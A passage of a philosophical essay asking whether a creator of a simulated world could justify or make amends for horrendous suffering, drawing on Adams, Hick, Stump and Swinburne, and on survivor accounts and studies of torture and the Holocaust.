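The analogy explains how people can come to accept a horror, but their acceptance does not show that the horror made their lives at least as good as they would have been without it. The soldiers might have made equally good friends in peacetime. Adams does not claim that people need horrors to enjoy intimacy with God, so it is hard to see how her account meets Chisholm's condition. If God would have given the victim the same intimacy anyway, the horror looks like another −100 that a greater good has outweighed.

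Treating the intimacy as infinitely good does not help. Infinity minus 100 is still infinity, so the victim would lose nothing from the horror, but she would also lose nothing from ten more. Adams seems to need the further claim that intimacy with a God who shared this suffering is a distinct good that no life without a horror could contain. Even then, Bell objects, victims could want to know why God did nothing to prevent the horror.

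A creator who is not God has much less to offer. If Adams is right about ordinary goods, nothing a programmer can add to a world will outweigh a horror, let alone defeat it. He could meet his victims in an afterlife and thank them for their suffering, as Adams describes God doing. But God's thanks are supposed to bring such joy because they come from God, and a programmer is an ordinary person with a powerful computer. Craigo-Snell makes a similar point about human love in *Wrestling with God*. Her friendship with Adams, who stood by her through some of the most difficult times of her life, gave those times a meaning they had lacked, but she denies that a merely human friendship could defeat a horror.

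The programmer might go further and enter the simulation to suffer alongside its inhabitants. Bell's main objection to Adams applies here too. He doubts that Christ's death, as Christians traditionally understand it, was a horror for Christ, because the Gospels present him as knowing what his death was for, so he probably never lost his sense of its meaning. A programmer who knows when the experiment will end has the same advantage over the people he has joined.

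### Helen Keller and ordinary goods

The claim that ordinary goods can never outweigh a horror is therefore very important. It covers every horror, so a single counterexample would refute it. Vitale's example of Helen Keller is one if her deafness and blindness were a horror and the rest of her life outweighed them.

Adams could answer that Keller's illness was not a horror for her, because some people bear easily what would crush others. But a horror only has to give prima facie reason to doubt that the person's life can be good overall, and anyone who saw Keller soon after her illness would have had strong reason to doubt it. Adams could also say that Keller's life was good because of God and not because of her achievements. Nothing we know about Keller could settle that, and someone who does not already share Adams's faith has little reason to believe it.

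So Vitale seems right that ordinary goods can outweigh some horrors. It is harder to show that these goods defeat them, because we would have to compare Keller's life with the one she would have had if she had kept her sight and hearing, and nobody knows how that life would have gone. Some of her achievements depended on her disabilities, because learning language without sight or hearing is a greater feat than learning it with them. Even so, that would have been a poor reason for a doctor who could have cured her to decline.

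Keller's case is also favourable, because her illness left her intellect intact and she had devoted help. Someone who slowly starves to death has no time to recover, and torture may destroy the very abilities that recovery requires. A simulator would not solve this problem by running the same childhood a thousand times and keeping only the run in which the child flourishes. The other 999 children would have suffered the same illness without recovering, and deleting them would not make up for their suffering.

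### What a simulator could offer

Of the unusual ways a simulator could make amends, a long happy afterlife is the most promising. It is the 500 in the worked example, and a creator with enough computing power could make it 5,000. That might outweigh the woman's horror, if ordinary goods can outweigh it at all. But no afterlife, however long, will defeat the horror if the creator could have given her the same afterlife without it. A rule that admits only victims of horrors to the afterlife would not help, since the horror would then be necessary only because the creator had made it so.

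Compensation also does not change the fact that the victim was harmed. Vitale imagines someone who drops a bag of five million dollars on you from a low-flying plane and breaks your arm. The money may immediately outweigh the injury, but he has still harmed you. Likewise, a creator who moves a woman straight from a torture chamber to paradise has still harmed her.

She may also be in no condition to enjoy paradise. In Adams's later work, as Craigo-Snell describes it, God defeats horrors in three stages. He first connects the horror with the victim's relationship to him, then heals her ability to find meaning in her life, and finally remakes the world so that people are no longer so vulnerable to horrors. A simulator cannot carry out the first stage, but it would have to attempt something like the other two even to compensate her properly. A woman who has come to believe under torture that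 she is nobody may find paradise empty until she can care about things again. She would also need good reason to believe that the same creator would not send her back.

Erasing her memory of the horror mostly hides it. Suppose the −100 consists of −40 for the torture itself and −60 for the years of nightmares and mistrust that follow. Prompt erasure might prevent the −60, a real benefit, but the −40 stays in the total because she still went through the torture. Erasure also makes the horror harder to defeat. On Adams's account, people whose horrors God has defeated can look back on them and not wish them away. She cannot take any attitude towards a horror she does not know about, so someone would first have to restore her memory.

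Erasure also makes the woman's judgment of her own life less reliable. If she says at eighty that she has had a wonderful life, we would normally give her opinion a lot of weight, but her creator has erased the memory most likely to change her mind. It would be different if she had asked for the erasure, knowing what she would lose, as a patient might ask for a drug that dulls a traumatic memory. She would then be choosing a treatment, and her creator would not be hiding the horror to make her life look better than it was.

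Restoring the woman from an earlier copy can look like the best remedy. Suppose the creator saves a copy of her just before the horror, when her life contains goods worth 80. After the torture, he deletes the damaged version, starts the saved one and gives it the happiness worth 500. The goods in the life on his screen now total 580, the same as in a life without the horror.

But the torture still happened to somebody. If we judge each continuous stream of experience separately, one stream ended at 80 − 100 = −20, while the other went on to 580. The restoration did nothing for the stream that suffered, which would have been much better off with the afterlife. If we say instead that one woman lived through both streams, restoration amounts to erasing her memory very thoroughly, and her total goes back to 480. The same reasoning applies to Schwitzgebel's simulator, which rewinds its whole world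 to a save point. Torture before the rewind still counts against the life of whoever suffered it, even if the world that continues contains no trace of it.

It would be better to use an earlier copy to repair the woman than to replace her. If torture has destroyed her ability to trust people or plan ahead, her creator could use the copy as a guide to restoring those abilities, and leave her memories alone unless she wants them gone. This would heal her, but it would not defeat the horror, because she would only be getting back what the torture took from her.

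## How far the soul-making defence reaches

The goods a simulator could give its victims mostly come after the horror and do not depend on it, so at best they outweigh it. Soul-making looks more promising because some virtues seem to include hardship. Nobody can be brave without danger, or forgive a person who has done nothing wrong. If a horror could be part of someone's courage or compassion in this way, a creator with only ordinary goods to offer might defeat it. Soul-making is probably the best defence available to a creator who is not God.

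### Hick's argument

Hick's version has roughly five premises:

1. Character that people form through their own free choices is worth more than the same character given to them ready-made.
2. People can form it only in a world with real dangers, where their choices can do harm.
3. They must also be free to ignore God, so God cannot be obvious to them.
4. Growth can continue after death.
5. It ends in a good so great that it makes all the suffering on the way worthwhile.

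Hick needs the first premise to give a reason why a creator should not simply make people brave and kind. A programmer might be able to copy a brave inhabitant's character into a new inhabitant, and the two would then act alike in every emergency. Hick has to say that the original's courage is worth more because of how she acquired it. This is plausible, since we admire a recovering alcoholic's sobriety more than that of someone who dislikes the taste of alcohol. But this extra value has to justify all the hardship, because copying would have produced everything else without it. It could easily justify some failures and some frightening nights, but it is much harder to believe that it justifies torture.

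Hick (2018), in *O mal e o Deus do amor*, the Portuguese translation of *Evil and the God of Love*, defends the second premise by answering David Hume, who asked why God does not step in to prevent all suffering. Hick imagines a world where God does: when a thief steals a million from a bank, another million appears in the vault, a murderer's bullet melts in the air, and someone who falls from the fifth floor floats gently to the ground. Hick thinks that words like "cruelty" and "injustice" would have no meaning in such a world, because nobody could hurt anyone. People also couldn't help each other, so they would never develop courage, honesty or concern for others. Even love would stay shallow, because its deepest form involves two people sharing each other's burdens through hard times.

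This is a good argument against removing all harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a world needs. Hick accepts that he has found only a very general connection between our kind of world and the growth of character. He also says if our world lacked its particular dangers, it would have to contain others, which suggests that soul-making needs some dangers but not necessarily the ones we have.

The third premise concerns what Hick calls "epistemic distance". The world seems to run as if there were no God, so that people can come to God freely. Hick thinks that people at this distance will almost inevitably put themselves first, and that much human cruelty follows. A programmer may not want anyone's faith or love, but a version of the premise could still apply. If inhabitants knew that an operator was watching and would stop every serious crime, they would have less reason to restrain themselves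 or protect one another.

Hick (1966), in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, an extract from the English original, explains the last two premises. Soul-making may continue in further "scenes" after death, and every life is eventually perfected. Otherwise, Hick says, God would lack either perfect love or full control over the world. In his view, everyone will share the same unending good, rather than receive joy in proportion to their suffering as compensation, and everyone will see that this good justified what they endured "in the course of attaining to it".

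That phrase leaves a gap in the argument. A man robbed on the way to his wedding may find the marriage well worth the journey, but he did not need the robbery to get married. Hick's argument justifies a horror only if the victim had no equally good route without it.

### Suffering that crushes people

Hick acknowledges that not every evil builds character. In a preface written in 2010, he names torture, Alzheimer's disease and abuse that destroys a child's developing personality among the evils he must address in the book.

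Hick is frankest when he responds to Hume's complaint that useful things often go beyond the point where they are useful, as when the wind that fills a sail becomes a hurricane. He says this raises really insoluble problems. People may need to work for their food, but he asks whether there must also be famines that kill thousands. He can see no gain to anybody's soul when a child dies of meningitis, or when a brain disease destroys a lively, intelligent woman's personality until she no longer recognises her closest relatives. Calamity sometimes makes a selfish person compassionate or a weak one strong, though he admits that nobody knows how often. But it can also crush people's characters and take away whatever virtue they had.

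Hick concedes that, as far as anyone can see, some suffering does the opposite of soul-making. He answers by appealing to mystery. He argues that if every misfortune either visibly did its victim good or fell only on people who deserved it, we would have little reason to pity sufferers or make sacrifices to help them. Hick thinks deep compassion needs a world where much suffering looks undeserved and useless, so the mystery itself contributes to soul-making. EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* objects that he would still have to weigh the harms against the benefits and show that a loving and all-powerful God could permit so much misery for this purpose.

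Another problem with the appeal to mystery is that the compassion Hick values depends on people not being fully convinced by his theodicy. Compassion requires only that suffering *look* pointless, and Hick believes that no suffering is pointless in the end. A person who became completely certain of this would seem to lose the reason for compassion that the mystery supplies.

A simulator also has much less right to appeal to mystery than God does. *Negative theology and meaningless suffering* warns theologians against absorbing the "mystery of suffering" into the "mystery of God". The temptation is at least understandable if God is beyond human understanding. But if a programmer puts a famine into a world, his colleagues can ask him what it is for, and "it's a mystery" would not be an acceptable answer.

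### Being of use, and flourishing

On Hick's account of mystery, a victim crushed by suffering may still help others become compassionate. Richard Swinburne argues that this can be good for the victim too, because being useful to others through one's suffering is itself highly valuable to the sufferer (Ron, 2025, *How reincarnations can resolve moral issues for non-sufferer-focused theodicies*). He also thinks that God may let one person suffer for another's benefit if God makes sure that the sufferer has a good life overall.

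The claim about usefulness has some truth in it. A woman who breaks her leg pulling a child out of a river may be glad that the injury was good for something, and a dying man may take comfort in helping researchers understand his disease. But these people have aims that their suffering serves. A prisoner whose torture makes strangers more compassionate has no such aim and may never hear of the strangers, so it seems forced to say that he has benefited. Ron notes that Swinburne's claim is highly contentious.

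Even if being useful always does the victim some good, that good would have to be enormous to defeat a horror. On the scale used earlier, where a horror was worth −100, a victim who gained 10 from being useful would still be 90 worse off. Swinburne's condition that the victim's life be good overall does not help much, because a creator could meet it with other goods that merely outweigh the horror.

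The philosopher Eleonore Stump takes a more demanding approach, requiring suffering to serve the sufferer's own flourishing. On her account, which Ron quotes, a person's suffering is defeated only if it brings a benefit that goes primarily to the sufferer, significantly outweighs the suffering, and would not have come without it. This approach avoids using one person for the sake of another.

The last condition can mean two things, however. The woman who met her husband in a survivors' group would not have met him without the horror, so the marriage may satisfy it. But to give a creator a good reason to allow the horror, the benefit must be one that the creator could not have given her in another way. It is difficult to think of any growth in character that clearly passes this test, even if many survivors do grow.

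### Victims who have no chance to grow

A child who dies of meningitis at two cannot become braver because of it, and a brain disease may destroy the very abilities a person needs to learn from anything. Hick replies that such people continue to grow after death. That would be good for them, but it seems to make their suffering in this life less necessary. If the child can reach perfection after death without terrible suffering, she did not need the meningitis, and if she must still suffer terribly in the next life, it is hard to see what purpose the meningitis served.

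The same problem would arise for a simulator who moved inhabitants crushed by suffering to a gentler world and helped them recover. Their later growth would come from the help and the challenges of the gentler world, where the simulator could have started them.

A defender might say that some people grow only by overcoming the damage a horror did to them. Such recovery, like learning to trust again after torture, is certainly an achievement, but it mostly returns the person to what they could do before. It would be strange to break someone's trust so that they could have the satisfaction of repairing it. Hick also wonders whether even heaven can heal deep scars. He suggests that universal forgiveness might transform them, or that the journey might be so long that people forget their earthly lives. A victim who forgot everything might keep some strength of character she had gained, but she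 could no longer understand what she had suffered or how it had helped her.

### When someone else does the growing

Often the person who grows is not the one who suffers. A massacre may inspire a journalist to great courage while its victims simply die. Ron describes the resulting objection in Kantian terms. If a God could easily have made a nearly identical world without Noam's suffering, but chooses the world with it so that Benaya may benefit, God seems to treat Noam merely as a means.

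Besides Swinburne's reply about usefulness, Ron mentions defences that rely on the victim's consent, whether the victim gives it afterwards or would have given it if asked. Consent may make a great difference when people choose to take risks for others. But a simulator could design victims who would always consent afterwards, or edit them until they did, and approval arranged this way would hardly excuse the simulator.

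Ron prefers a more ambitious solution. He borrows philosopher Dustin Crummett's idea that a general policy of allowing suffering wrongs nobody if every person gains more from it than they lose. But some people die in infancy, and others have lives that horrors seem to ruin completely. Ron therefore adds reincarnation, so that people who mainly suffered in one life can gain from others' suffering in another. A simulator could do this by giving the simulation's inhabitants a series of lives.

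Suppose there are ten inhabitants. Over several lives, each suffers one horror worth −100 and gains 15 in growth from each of the horrors the other nine suffer. Everyone ends up 35 better off than in a world without suffering or growth, since 9 × 15 − 100 = 35. But if the creator could instead give each of them a hardship worth −10, and each hardship gave the other nine growth worth 10, everyone would be 80 better off. The numbers are invented, and Adams would deny that horrors belong on such a scale. Still, the example shows that a policy can benefit everyone and be much worse for everyone than a milder one. The fair spread of benefits through reincarnation is therefore no reason to think that any of the suffering has to be horrendous.

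### Why lesser hardships might not be enough

Ordinary life already offers many opportunities for soul-making. People become patient by looking after small children and learn courage from being ill, holding unpopular opinions and knowing they will die. This raises the question of why a creator could not remove the horrors and leave the rest.

Hick answers that we call evils exceptional only by comparison with other evils. If God had removed Hitler in infancy, we would complain about Mussolini. If God had prevented the Second World War, we would ask about the First, and then about the American Civil War and the Napoleonic Wars. Hick sees no point at which God could stop removing evils before we reach a world with very little human freedom.

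He is right that every world with any evil has a worst evil, and that its inhabitants might complain about it. But whether an evil is a horror does not depend on whether it is the worst one. If the worst thing that ever happened to anybody were a broken leg, people would probably make a great fuss about broken legs, but a broken leg would still give them no reason to doubt that their lives could be good. A creator could remove only the evils that do give such reason. The exact boundary would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but a vague boundary can still exclude the clearest cases.

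A stronger reply is that people have serious responsibility only if they can do something terrible. Ron reports Swinburne's view that the freedom to harm or benefit others is a gift because it makes us responsible for their well-being. Hick similarly argues that if a convenient accident removed every would-be tyrant, people would not need to be vigilant or make sacrifices for freedom, and the struggle for justice would become unreal. He compares such a world to a television series in which the hero always wins.

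This is the best reason for allowing the possibility of horrors, and it has some force. People who abolish torture in their own country achieve something they could not have achieved if a creator had abolished it for them, and their descendants have something important to protect. The objection that nobody actually needs to commit a horror does not defeat this reason, because a creator who always stepped in at the last moment would also remove the possibility.

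But responsibility comes in degrees, and a great deal of it would remain without horrors. Parents could still neglect their children's education, employers could still ruin people's livelihoods, and a careless driver could still kill someone. Avoiding these harms is a serious responsibility by any normal standard. We also don't usually think that giving people the power to do more harm benefits them. A government that bans nerve gas takes away the responsibility of choosing not to use it, and is right to do so because potential victims have a much greater interest in not being gassed than anyone has in facing a weightier decision.

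The defender can reply that a government adds to a world that is already dangerous, whereas a creator decides whether the world has serious dangers at all. This distinction is fair, but it supports only the choice to make a dangerous world. Hick concedes that the most extreme natural evils go far beyond what character needs. The most extreme human cruelty can crush people just as completely, so it probably goes beyond what character needs too.

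### The duty to prevent suffering

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen has raised a difficulty for views like Stump's. If suffering always benefits its victim, it is hard to explain why we have a duty to prevent it. Suppose you see a man beating a child. If you are sure that the beating will leave her better off overall, you seem to have no more reason to stop it for her sake than to stop a dentist from treating her.

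Ignorance does not solve the problem. You may have no idea *how* the child will benefit, but someone who accepts the theory believes that she will. (You could still object to the man's cruelty, but this would make your intervention mostly about him.)

A defender might say that the child can receive the benefit only if nobody stops the beating, and that God will give her something equally good if somebody does. This restores the duty to stop the beating, but it also means that she did not need it. If instead rescuing her would deprive her of the good, the duty is again in doubt. Stump thinks that we should do what we can to stop suffering and help those in need. She would have to explain why this is also best for the people we help.

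Hick is in a better position here because he denies that suffering has any value of its own. It contributes to God's plan through what people do to overcome it, such as helping one another. On this view, the beating is an opportunity for someone to stop it. But this leaves out horrors that nobody has a chance to fight, such as a woman's death under torture in a secret cellar. Even when a rescuer arrives, much of the benefit goes to the rescuer.

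If the creator of a soul-making simulation persuaded its inhabitants that every horror in their world benefited its victim, they might stop preventing horrors, and some of the virtues that were supposed to justify the world would disappear. A creator who allows horrors in order to build character may therefore also need to hide that purpose from the inhabitants.

### What a designer could do instead

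A designer of computed worlds has options that Hick did not consider. The simplest is to cap the intensity of pain, so that injuries would hurt as they do now up to a limit, and worse injuries would hurt no more than that. Inhabitants could still die, lose people they love and fear both. A firefighter who entered a burning building would still need courage, because she would be risking her life.

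Hick's objection to a different improvement to human nature does not apply to a pain cap. Hume wished that people had a greater capacity for hard work, and Hick answered that criminals as well as police would then work twice as hard, leaving the world much as it was. A cap would limit the pain torturers could inflict, while nurses would still have plenty of pain to relieve and could do their work just as well.

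It is also hard to argue that a cap on pain would spoil courage, because human beings almost certainly have one already. A human nervous system can presumably produce only so much pain. If other creatures could feel pain a hundred times worse than our worst, we would not conclude that human courage is a sham, or that God should have made us more like them. If our own limit is compatible with real virtue, a somewhat lower limit probably is too.

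A second option is to use unconscious stand-ins as victims. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider simulations in which some characters have no experience, either because they follow simple scripts or because they are full "zombies" that behave like conscious people. They raise this while estimating what sort of simulation we might be living in, not as a way to protect anyone. But a creator could use it to protect people, for example by making everyone who dies in a massacre a stand-in.

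This would conflict with soul-making as its defenders usually understand it. *The Soul-Making Theodicy* describes the view as holding that people can develop virtue, or respond virtuously, only when they confront "actual instances of evil". The claim about developing virtue seems doubtful. If a rescuer cannot tell that the people in a burning house lack consciousness, trying to save them should shape her character just as much as saving conscious people would. The claim about responding virtuously is more plausible, since she has not saved anybody and would presumably be dismayed to find out.

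Replacing victims with stand-ins may also fail to protect the people around them. If a murdered child is a stand-in, his conscious mother still believes that someone has killed her son, and she may suffer a horror even though he did not. The creator could make her a stand-in too, but her husband and friends might still suffer. The creator might have to replace a large part of the population to prevent horrors this way. A stand-in victim also doesn't spare the killer, who believes that he has murdered a child and has to live as the sort of person who would.

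The third option is to suspend a victim's experience. Turchin and colleagues suggest that even a benevolent AI might simulate the human past if it turned off people's experience whenever their pain rose above a threshold. The victims would still behave as if they were in agony and would later have false memories of it, but nobody would have felt it.

We can compare this with erasing memories using the earlier example of a horror worth −100, where the torture accounted for −40 and its aftermath for −60.

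| What the creator does | Torture itself | Aftermath | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −40 | −60 | −100 |
| Promptly erases the memory | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Suspends experience but leaves false memories | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Suspends experience and leaves no memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is based on the assumption that false memories of torture do as much damage as true ones. If so, suspending experience alone prevents the torment but may not prevent the horror, because the woman may still come to believe that she is nobody. Also leaving her without the memories would spare her completely, though her scars and the way her friends treat her might puzzle her.

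Suspension may also be hard to achieve. If Chalmers is right that a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious, the operator cannot simulate the woman's brain in full and leave out the experience. It would have to produce her screams by some cruder process and add the memories later. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether zombies are possible and note that consciousness could be a general side effect of computation. If it is, the process that produces the screams might also suffer, and the creator would have concealed the suffering without preventing it.

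### Deception and hollow virtue

A critic could say that these worlds are fake. Their inhabitants think they are facing the worst and saving one another from it, but someone has secretly ensured that the worst never happens. On this view, their courage and compassion are hollow.

The charge does not work against a pain cap, because a cap need not involve any false beliefs. Inhabitants could discover the cap and so know how bad pain can get in their world, just as we roughly know how bad it can get in ours.

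The objection is much more serious against stand-ins. A man who spends forty years with a wife who has no inner life has missed something that matters enormously to him, however happy he feels. False memories of torture are less bad, but they still leave someone badly wrong about their own past. Still, it is a strange objection for a defender of horrors to rely on, because most people would surely rather have a false memory of torture than be tortured and remember it accurately.

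A creator could reduce the deception by telling inhabitants that experience switches off above a certain level of pain, without saying when this has happened. The inhabitants might then care less about preventing torture, which is a milder form of Maitzen's difficulty. But they would still have good reason to prevent it, because its aftermath would be real.

Deception does not always make virtue hollow, either. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is brave even if the grenade turns out to be a dud. His courage depends on what he believed and what he was willing to give up. But he rescued no one, because his friends were never in danger. So a world with stand-ins would contain real courage but fewer real rescues. That loss seems small compared with the harm of supplying conscious victims so that the rescues can be genuine.

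Hick also cannot easily object to all concealment, because the God he describes stays hidden and leaves people in a world that looks as if it had no maker. He could reply that leaving a question open differs from planting a false answer. The distinction is reasonable, and it favours the cap over the other two devices.

The cap on pain would not prevent all horrors, because they involve much more than intense pain. A torturer who could not push a prisoner's pain past the limit could still keep him awake for a week, humiliate him in front of his family and make him betray his brother. To prevent this, a creator would have to change what people can do to one another, or watch them and step in. Hick's worry about a world where help always arrives in time is strongest here, although a creator who stepped in only to prevent horrors would still leave many other harms for people to protect one another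 from.

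## What torture and degradation do to a person

The case for soul-making and the protection a cap on pain would offer both depend on how torture does its damage. A person can grow through hardship only if she can still make something of what has happened to her. Several survivors of torture and the Nazi camps, and several scholars of torture, describe suffering that takes this ability away. If they are right, a creator who allows such suffering to improve someone's character may destroy that character.

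### How torture could destroy meaning

The essayist Jean Améry, whom the Nazis tortured and imprisoned between 1943 and 1945, thought the damage begins with the first blow. In *The Experience of Torture*, Améry (1966) points out that injured people normally expect help, whether from a doctor or, even on a battlefield, from a Red Cross ambulance. A prisoner whom a policeman punches cannot defend himself and knows that nobody is coming to help. Améry says that a part of the prisoner's life ends at this moment and can never be revived.

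His reason is about lost trust and has little to do with pain. In a passage that German History in Documents and Images reproduces, he describes the skin as a border and says he can trust the world only if he feels on it what he wants to feel. Someone with a chance of hitting back may restore the border and the trust. A boxer takes far harder punches than the prisoner and may still go home content. The prisoner has learnt that other people can do whatever they like to him, and he would learn the same in a world that limited how much pain anyone could feel.

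Twenty-two years after his torture, Améry wrote that anyone who has succumbed to torture can no longer feel at home in the world, a line quoted in Eurozine's *Memory displaced*. One man's experience cannot show this about everybody. Améry himself seems to have lost his trust in the world but kept a good deal else, and it isn't clear that he lost the capacity for meaning. *Radical Humanism* presents his later moral rebellion as an attempt to recover that trust, and somebody who spends years on such an attempt still has a purpose. His eventual suicide does not settle the matter either, since *Radical Humanism* connects it with his ruined health and his resignation as people came to treat the victims of Nazism as troublemakers.

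In *The Body in Pain*, the literary scholar Elaine Scarry (1985) gives pain itself a larger role, starting from the difficulty of putting physical pain into words. Moore (1998), in a short summary of the book also titled *The Body in Pain*, explains that under torture the victim's reality shrinks to an awareness of pain while the torturer's world remains fully present. For a prisoner who has given twenty years to a trade union, for example, the names of its members become sounds that might make the pain stop. The interrogator's questions and the world they refer to no longer mean anything to him. *Rethinking Body in Pain* (2016) quotes the next stage of Scarry's argument, in which language breaks down along with the self it used to express.

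Scarry describes torment convincingly, but torment ends, and her account does not explain very well why the damage lasts. *Pain as Yardstick* (2016) reads Améry as saying that extreme pain changes a person's world by imposing a new measure on it, which may explain why. A survivor might, for example, judge every later promise by how much it would be worth in a cell.

Scarry leaves room for recovery. She writes that word, self and voice are "lost, or nearly lost", and an extract in Drisha's *Theological Justification in the Midst of Tragedy* (2022) describes how healing it can be when a human voice reaches an isolated prisoner. The political theorist Judith Shklar complained in the London Review of Books that only a few pages of Scarry's book concern torture and that these are "at best misleading". Her judgment is harsh, but Scarry's theory does need evidence about how survivors fare.

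The philosopher David Sussman argues that torture harms victims through what it makes them do. His central claim, quoted in *What makes torture wrong, according to David Sussman?* (2010), is that torture forces the victim into "colluding against himself through his own affects and emotions". If interrogators hurt a prisoner to get his brother's address and tell him he can end the pain by talking, his own longing for relief pushes him to help them. Talking would betray his brother, but if he stays silent, he may feel that he is prolonging his own agony. He feels both powerless and responsible. The political theorist Maureen Ramsay, in *Maureen Ramsay on torture*, describes this as a systematic mockery of the moral relations between people.

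Sussman's account helps explain why survivors may feel ashamed of what others did to them. But he is asking what makes torture wrong, and it would be wrong in this way even if the victim recovered completely within a week. He describes a way torture could destroy someone's self-respect, but how often this happens is a separate question.

In *If This Is a Man* (1947), Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, described prisoners whom the camp had broken completely. Known in camp slang as *Muselmänner*, they marched and worked in silence, had stopped responding to those around them, and soon died. Starvation, cold and exhaustion did this to them more than interrogation did. Levi thought they were already too empty to really suffer, though he was judging from outside and may have been wrong. If he was right, a horror can continue after the suffering has stopped, because a man who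 no longer suffers only because so little of him is left has not been rescued. These prisoners are also the clearest example of what Weil called affliction.

### Degradation without pain

To degrade someone is to treat her as less than a person in a way she cannot refuse or answer. The last condition matters because people sometimes accept such treatment for their own reasons. For example, an actor who crawls across the stage on a leash is not degraded, because he agreed to the part and can walk off.

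Degradation often comes with pain but does not require it. If the guards in a comfortable prison feed a professor well and never touch him, but make him bark for his dinner every evening in front of his former students, they degrade him without causing him physical pain. Shame is arguably a kind of pain, but people can be degraded without feeling shame. Hospital staff who pose a sedated patient for obscene photographs degrade her even though she feels nothing. A slave whose owners have raised him to believe that he exists for their convenience may also feel no shame, and this makes his degradation more complete.

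Pain can also occur without degradation. *Pain and Powerlessness* cites women who choose natural childbirth and do not regard the excruciating pain as an evil, because they associate it with a joyful event. It argues that the evil of physical torture lies in the connection between pain and its context, which includes fear, uncertainty and being wholly in an enemy's power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on torture likewise says that the practices it lists, such as denying someone food, water or sleep for days or weeks, presuppose control over the victim's body.

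Degradation is horrendous only when it is severe enough to give reason to doubt that the person's life as a whole can be good. A teacher who makes a boy wear a dunce's cap degrades him, but one unpleasant afternoon does not raise that doubt. The patient under sedation may also live exactly as she would have otherwise, at least if she never learns about the photographs. The slave's degradation is plainly horrendous, and the professor's may be if the barking goes on for years.

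Degrading treatment is also distinct from its results. Guards can treat a prisoner as an animal for ten years without his ever believing he is one. Public Discourse similarly argues that torture, as an attack on someone's personal integrity, is unacceptable even if it leaves no noticeable physical damage and the victim eventually returns to more or less full functioning. A rule that required proof of lasting damage would therefore permit some treatment it ought to forbid.

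### Frankl's case for meaning in the camps

Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz and several other camps, thought that life could still have meaning there. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946) he argues that people who cannot escape suffering remain free to choose their attitude to it. He remembers a few prisoners who went through the huts comforting others and giving away their last piece of bread, and says they were enough to prove that the camp could not take this freedom away.

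The few prisoners who kept a sense of meaning refute the claim that the camps always destroyed it. But they don't show that everyone could have kept it, any more than a few eighty-year-olds who run marathons show that every eighty-year-old could. Levi's silent prisoners are very hard to reconcile with Frankl's view that prisoners could still choose their attitude. If they were still free to choose a better one, their condition was partly their own fault, which is a terrible thing to say about people who were starving to death.

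The literary scholar Lawrence Langer criticised Frankl along these lines in *Versions of Survival* (1982). He thought Frankl described the camps in a language of spiritual freedom and noble suffering that belonged to the world outside. Prisoners often faced what Langer called "choiceless choices", in which their captors had fixed the options and every one was dreadful. A mother who could either die with her child or abandon him to save herself had a choice of a sort, but it would be grotesque to call it an opportunity for inner growth.

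Langer's criticism works well against Frankl's general theory, but it does not show that Frankl was wrong about himself. Frankl reports that he kept going partly by imagining himself lecturing on the psychology of the camps. Améry, who also grew up in Austria and was in Auschwitz, had the opposite experience. Eurozine's *Living without* explains that he arrived as a self-proclaimed intellectual and that the camp deprived him of the intellect he had held most dear. Someone who met both men in 1938 probably could not have predicted which of them would find his education useful in Auschwitz.

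Frankl gives very little help to a creator trying to justify suffering. His advice may console a prisoner, but it doesn't justify building the camp. He wrote about suffering that people cannot avoid, and he held that they should remove its cause when they can.

### What studies of survivors have found

Personal accounts of torture cannot establish how common its effects are. The largest body of evidence on torture concerns mental illness. *Association of torture and other potentially traumatic events with mental health outcomes* (Steel et al., 2009) combined 181 surveys of 81,866 refugees and other people affected by conflict in 40 countries. The pooled rates were 30.6% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 30.8% for depression.

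The individual surveys behind these averages found rates of PTSD ranging from 0% to 99%. Some of this variation came from the methods, since smaller surveys, non-random samples and self-report questionnaires tended to give higher rates. After adjusting for this, Steel and colleagues found that reported torture was the factor most strongly associated with PTSD, with an odds ratio of 2.01 (1 would mean no association). For depression, the odds ratio for reported torture was 1.48.

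The PTSD figure comes from comparing whole surveys, so it does not show that torture doubles a person's odds of the disorder. Places where torture is common may be worse in other ways too. Evidence about individuals also links torture to worse mental health. *A randomized controlled trial of mental health interventions for survivors* cites a study of Iraqi refugees in the United States, in which those who reported torture had 4.32 times the odds of mental distress of those who did not.

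*Mental Health of Refugees and Torture Survivors* (Abu Suhaiban, Grasser and Javanbakht, 2019) reports one of the highest figures, a PTSD rate of 88.3% in one group of torture survivors. But researchers often find torture survivors through clinics, where people who are coping well are less likely to go. PTSD and depression are also different from losing the capacity for meaning. A woman may have nightmares every week and still love her work and her children, and someone with no diagnosis may see no point in anything.

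Holocaust survivors provide some of the best evidence about how torture and degradation affect a whole life, because researchers have followed them into old age. *Surviving the holocaust* (Barel et al., 2010) compared survivors with people who had no Holocaust background, using 71 samples and 12,746 participants. In the samples that researchers had not selected for having problems or seeking help, survivors were on average 0.22 standard deviations less well adjusted. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen survivor would be worse adjusted than a randomly chosen comparison person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

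That gap is surprisingly small after a genocide, but it averages many kinds of outcome, and survivors did much worse on some than on others. Pacific Standard's *Among Men, Holocaust Survivors Live Longer Lives* reports that the same research found substantially more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among survivors but no worse physical health.

A smaller 2021 study, *Lifelong impact of extreme stress on the human brain*, is especially useful because it also includes survivors' judgments of their own lives. Its reported percentages imply 44 survivors and a comparison group of 31.

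| Result | Holocaust survivors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting symptoms of chronic stress | 47.7% | 6.5% |
| Symptoms of depression | 34.1% | 9.7% |
| Well-being low enough to count as "maladjusted" | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Self-reported post-traumatic growth | 70.5% | 35.5% |

Of the 44 survivors, 31 (70.5%) said that the Holocaust had had a lifelong negative influence on them, and 35 (79.6%) said that they were satisfied with their personal lives. At least 22 of them, half the group, must have said both. The two answers seem compatible, since survivors could judge their lives good without pretending that the horror had done them no harm.

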